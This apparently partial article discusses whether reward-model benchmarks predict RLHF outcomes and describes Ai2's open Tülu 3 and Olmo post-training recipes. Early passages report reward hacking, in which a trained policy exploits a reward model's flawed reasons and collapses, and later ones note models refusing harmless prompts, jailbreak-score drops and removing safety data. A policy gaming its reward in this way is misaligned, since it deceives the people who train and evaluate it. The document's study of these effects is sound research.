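Lai and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores can predict reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. They chose two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before picking an answer. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on the pairwise version of the benchmark, and RRM-32B scored 88.5. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

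Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the reward models' reasons for their choices. A reward model might correctly choose a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments would learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. These rates depend on the judgment of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The difference may also have arisen partly because Qwen3-14B and the policy belong to the same model family. Whatever the cause, the benchmark score did not predict the collapse.

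*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a failure closer to the one Razin and colleagues' theory describes. An 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but late in training it gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and produced the better policy. The researchers closely examined the scores for only eight groups of four answers, but this led them to recommend choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains.

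### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues say that a high score on an accuracy benchmark is necessary for good RLHF results but doesn't guarantee them. For best-of-N sampling, a developer can reasonably pick a reward model from the leaderboard. Lambert recommended the benchmark for this use and for filtering data in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. For RLHF, Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of its weights. This means using the same preference data and training settings, but starting from a model from the same lineage as the policy.

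Their 120 training runs give some idea of what a good recipe contains. Combining Ai2's preference data with a set from Skywork, another developer of reward models, worked better than using either alone on every base model where they tried all three options. With Tülu 3 8B SFT as the base, the average score was 63.5 with Ai2's data, 66.7 with Skywork's and 68.2 with both. But some of a reward model's ability comes from its base and doesn't transfer with the recipe. For instance, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct did better in Math than those built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who follows the advice may therefore get a better policy even though the reward model has a lower benchmark score.

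A second epoch, or pass through the data, also improved some reward models in these runs, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting. For eight of the 18 combinations of base model and data, the best reward model had trained for two epochs. The benefit depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With Ai2's data and a low rate, scores went from 60.0 after one epoch to 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. With a rate about seven times higher, they fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. Even the reward model that scored 49.8 raised the policy to 60.2 in PPO, so its extra epochs did no visible harm there. Training details like these can rarely be recovered from a finished reward model's weights, so other developers can copy them only if someone publishes them.

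## What is in the open recipes, and why does openness matter for alignment research?

Ai2 published these details for a complete post-training pipeline in November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They released the data, the code and a copy of the model after each stage. Meta has not released Llama 3.1's training data, so only the post-training is open.

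### Prompts and finetuning

The team surveyed public datasets, checked their licenses and used 939,344 prompts for SFT. It left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the people who shared them had not agreed to their use in training. Where public data ran short, the team had GPT-4o write new prompts. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write thousands of prompts, so the team included in each request one of about 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher.

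Training data often contains test questions, which inflates scores. The team searched for runs of eight tokens shared by a training prompt and a test question. A question counted as leaked if such runs covered more than half of its tokens, and a dataset counted as contaminated if it contained more than 2% of any test's questions. This method also caught mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers. The team had to delete 11.3% of the examples in one mathematics dataset.

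To choose the SFT data, the researchers first built a separate mix for each skill to see roughly how good the model could get at it. They then combined the mixes and later tested what each part contributed. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and every other score changed by less than two points.

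### Preference data without human labelers

For the DPO stage, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and the team picked the rejected answer at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, one of the four answers came from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Including these "on-policy" answers gave better results than using only other models' answers. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

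The values in these pairs therefore come partly from GPT-4o and from the four criteria Ai2 chose. In a test on 10,000 prompts, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge lowered the trained model's average score only from 57.3 to 57.2. The two judges may still differ in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

The team used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length in tokens, |y|:

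(β / |y|) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Standard DPO sums the log ratio over all tokens, so a long answer can gain a large implicit reward from many small changes. Length-normalized DPO removes that advantage by dividing by length. In an early comparison, the starting model averaged 55.7. The best length-normalized run reached 57.3, compared with 55.2 for standard DPO and 55.5 for PPO with a reward model. The comparison somewhat favored length-normalized DPO, because the team tried six settings for it, one for standard DPO and two for PPO.

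In a later comparison, PPO came close to DPO, but it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. Lambert and colleagues also preferred DPO because a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well PPO will work.

### Rewards from a program

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model's score with the result of a check, v(x, y). On average over its own answers, the policy maximizes

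v(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where v(x, y) is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose β is 0.05 and the log ratio for an answer is 20. The penalty for drift is then 1, so a correct answer earns 9 and an incorrect one −1.

The team used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The program ignores the reasoning, so a right answer reached by faulty steps earns the full reward of 10. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

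A trained reward model still has a small role as the starting point for the value model, a network whose forecast PPO compares with the reward for each answer. This worked better than starting from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's reward made the results noisier, so the team left them out of the final recipe.

Checkable rewards didn't prevent overoptimization. When the team lowered β, the policy drifted further from its starting point, and its average score across all tests usually fell.

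The table shows the stages for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model.

| Model | Average | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B after SFT | 77.5 | 63.4 | 30.4 | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 79.6 | 59.9 | 49.8 | 85.5 |
| After RLVR | 80.7 | 67.3 | 51.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 79.0 | 66.6 | 38.5 | 86.8 |

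DPO improved chat by almost 20 points but lowered the score on MATH, a test of competition problems, by 3.5 points. RLVR more than made up that loss. At this size the team used only MATH's training problems for RLVR, and it ran out of computing time after 75 steps, while the score was still rising.

### Development and unseen tests

Researchers who repeatedly adjust a recipe to raise scores on certain tests may end up with a model that does well only on those tests. The Tülu 3 team therefore used 12 tests during development and did not look at scores on seven others until the models were finished.

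The unseen tests revealed some overfitting. DPO raised the 70B model's MATH score from 53.7 to 62.3, but its score on an unseen mathematics test fell from 49.7 to 49.4. Lambert and colleagues think this happened mainly because the model had learned to write in the mathematical notation that MATH expects, which hurt its performance on other tests.

Tülu 3 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by 76.2 to 74.1 on the development tests but lost by 47.2 to 51.3 on the unseen ones, and the 8B models show the same reversal. Outsiders can't check whether Meta used some of the "unseen" tests in its own development. Still, Tülu 3's advantage over Meta's post-training appears only on the tests that guided its design. The team had no unseen safety test, so it couldn't check the safety scores this way.

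### Morrison's part and *Merge to Learn*

The paper's contributions section, which gives each author's main role, lists Morrison among seven people who developed the SFT models, work that included training them and curating their data. It doesn't list him under preference tuning, reinforcement learning or evaluation.

Morrison had led a study of a related problem, how to add a skill to a model that has already been through SFT. Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, compared three methods on Llama 2 7B. Continued finetuning trains the existing model further on the new data. Retraining starts again from the pretrained model with old and new data together. Merging trains the pretrained model on the new data alone and then adds a fraction ω of the resulting change in weights to the general model:

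θ_final = θ_general + ω (θ_skill − θ_pretrained)

Setting ω to the number of new examples divided by the number of general ones worked well. For safety, this gives 66,161 / 275,464, or 0.24. The safety data paired harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4.

| Model | General skills | Safety | Answers harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
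| Merged with safety | 50.3 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Merged with safety, science and coding | 51.1 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| Retrained on all three | 50.1 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Continued finetuning on all three | 40.3 | 99.8 | 16.0 |

Continued finetuning produced a model that refused almost everything, including most harmless prompts. Merging made the model somewhat less safe than retraining did, but kept it useful. When the researchers tried five settings of each method for safety, merging took 517 training steps and retraining took 12,311.

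The data may explain part of this result. Safety training that contains only refusals does little to teach a model when it should help. The Tülu 3 team later found that adding contrasting prompts reduced needless refusals, so retraining might have done better with such data. Merging several skills also caused interference. Merging science alone raised the original model's science score from 27.8 to 34.8, but merging three skills lowered it to 26.6. Morrison and colleagues did not test models that had been through RLHF.

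### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 next applied the recipe to language models whose pretraining data it had also released. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) kept the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR but used only models with permissive licenses to generate answers for the preference data. Some settings had to change. For example, OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. After RLVR, the 13B model was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version, so the team ran two more rounds of RLVR, first on GSM8K and then on MATH.

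For the 1B and 32B models, the team replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt with one another, so it needs no value model, and the switch removed the recipe's last use of the reward model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both still go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and start reinforcement learning from the pretrained model. The team also extended reinforcement learning to code and general chat. A program can test code by running it but can't confirm that a chat reply is good, so chat brings back the problem of finding a reliable score. The Instruct preference data favors concise answers, which counters the usual bias towards length.

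OLMo 2's contributions list credits Morrison with work on the post-trained models, again including training and data curation. *Olmo 3* names him as one of 30 core contributors. Ai2 followed Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, whose 32B Think model was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. It scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B, but scored lower than Qwen on graduate-level science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. Lambert later wrote on Interconnects that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3, though colleagues did good work in spring 2026.

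### The case for publishing recipes

On his homepage, Morrison calls himself "a strong supporter of open science" but doesn't explain why, though he and his co-authors make the case in their papers. According to Lambert and colleagues, the data and recipes are the most important part of post-training and the least transparent. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

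Openness lets researchers trace a behavior to its source. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where some studies found that spurious rewards improved a model as much as correct ones. The reward may hardly matter, or the model may have already seen the test questions, so that training only brought out memorized answers. Nobody can rule out the second explanation when the earlier training data is secret. For RL-Zero, the team removed prompts that overlapped with the model's earlier training data, so that other researchers could study the effect of the reward itself.

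Scores from each stage can also reveal side effects. In all four sizes of OLMo 2, safety fell after DPO and again after RLVR. At 32B, RLVR raised MATH from 46.8 to 49.7 but lowered safety from 91.9 to 85.9, and the average score stayed at 68.8. Tülu 3 8B followed the same pattern, and its score on one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 at the end. The RLVR prompts cover only mathematics and checkable constraints, so that stage doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Anyone can test this explanation by downloading the models from before and after the drop.

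Published recipes also let others rerun one stage with a single change. The SFT stage for Tülu 3 8B took six hours on 32 GPUs and the DPO stage ten hours on eight, which some university groups can afford. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tülu 3 checkpoints and varied the preference data, which they couldn't have done with a finished model alone.

Other studies use the intermediate checkpoints. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints to find out when a model's answers become more alike. It also suppresses the Think models' written reasoning to separate the effect of that format from that of the weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus to study how post-training changes a model's use of the information it represents. The researchers included these models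 because their training data is known, and the staged checkpoints let them follow the change step by step.

The Tülu 3 team also reported several failed experiments, which are useful to other researchers. Online DPO, in which a reward model compares the policy's new answers during training, barely improved GSM8K scores and lowered MATH scores. Rejection sampling, which uses a judge to pick the best of several answers as new training data, gained little for the compute it required. The team also found that changing only the random seed moved the 70B SFT model's average score between 70.0 and 72.6, so a two-point difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

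### Objections

Results from small open models may not hold for the largest ones. In the open recipes, for example, RLVR raised GSM8K by 3.3 points at 8B but not at all at 70B, where the score was already 93.5. But DPO raised the average score at every size from 1B to 405B. Small experiments can refute general claims more easily than they can establish them. RewardBench 2 showed with only a few 8B reward models that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good RLHF results, but its advice about lineage needs testing at larger scale.

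Another objection is that open recipes help people remove safeguards. The Tülu 3 experiment shows how someone might do this: leaving out the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and left other skills almost intact. However, Meta had already released the pretrained weights, and most of the SFT prompts came from public datasets, so people able to run the recipe could have trained an unsafe model without it. Even without safety data, the Tülu 3 model scored 74.7 on safety, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 75.2. The experiment also helps developers by suggesting that they can add safety data without giving up other skills. The objection depends on how much a published recipe adds to what an attacker can already do with open weights, which the experiment doesn't measure.

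Lambert, who led much of this work, judged in his 2026 farewell post on Interconnects that the gap between fully open post-training recipes and those of other labs was about as wide as ever and still growing. He pointed to newer areas where other labs were improving quickly, such as training models to carry out long tasks as agents. Tülu 3 had left tool use and agents to future work, and its training conversations averaged only 2.4 turns.

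Lambert replies that Ai2's best work serves as research infrastructure. Public recipes let many researchers ask specific questions about training that Ai2 could never answer alone, and he had recently met many graduate students building on Olmo. He accepts that some research needs vast computing resources but calls it myopic to think that only work inside closed labs matters. He also argues that the public needs independent scientists who can explain AI without working for the companies that sell it.

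This is a good argument for using open recipes to study how SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning work, since that doesn't require the best available model. It is weaker for problems that arise only with newer methods. If leading labs depend on training stages that no open recipe contains, outside researchers can't rerun those stages or trace their side effects. Lambert wrote that he would like to close the gap but wasn't sure he would manage it that year.
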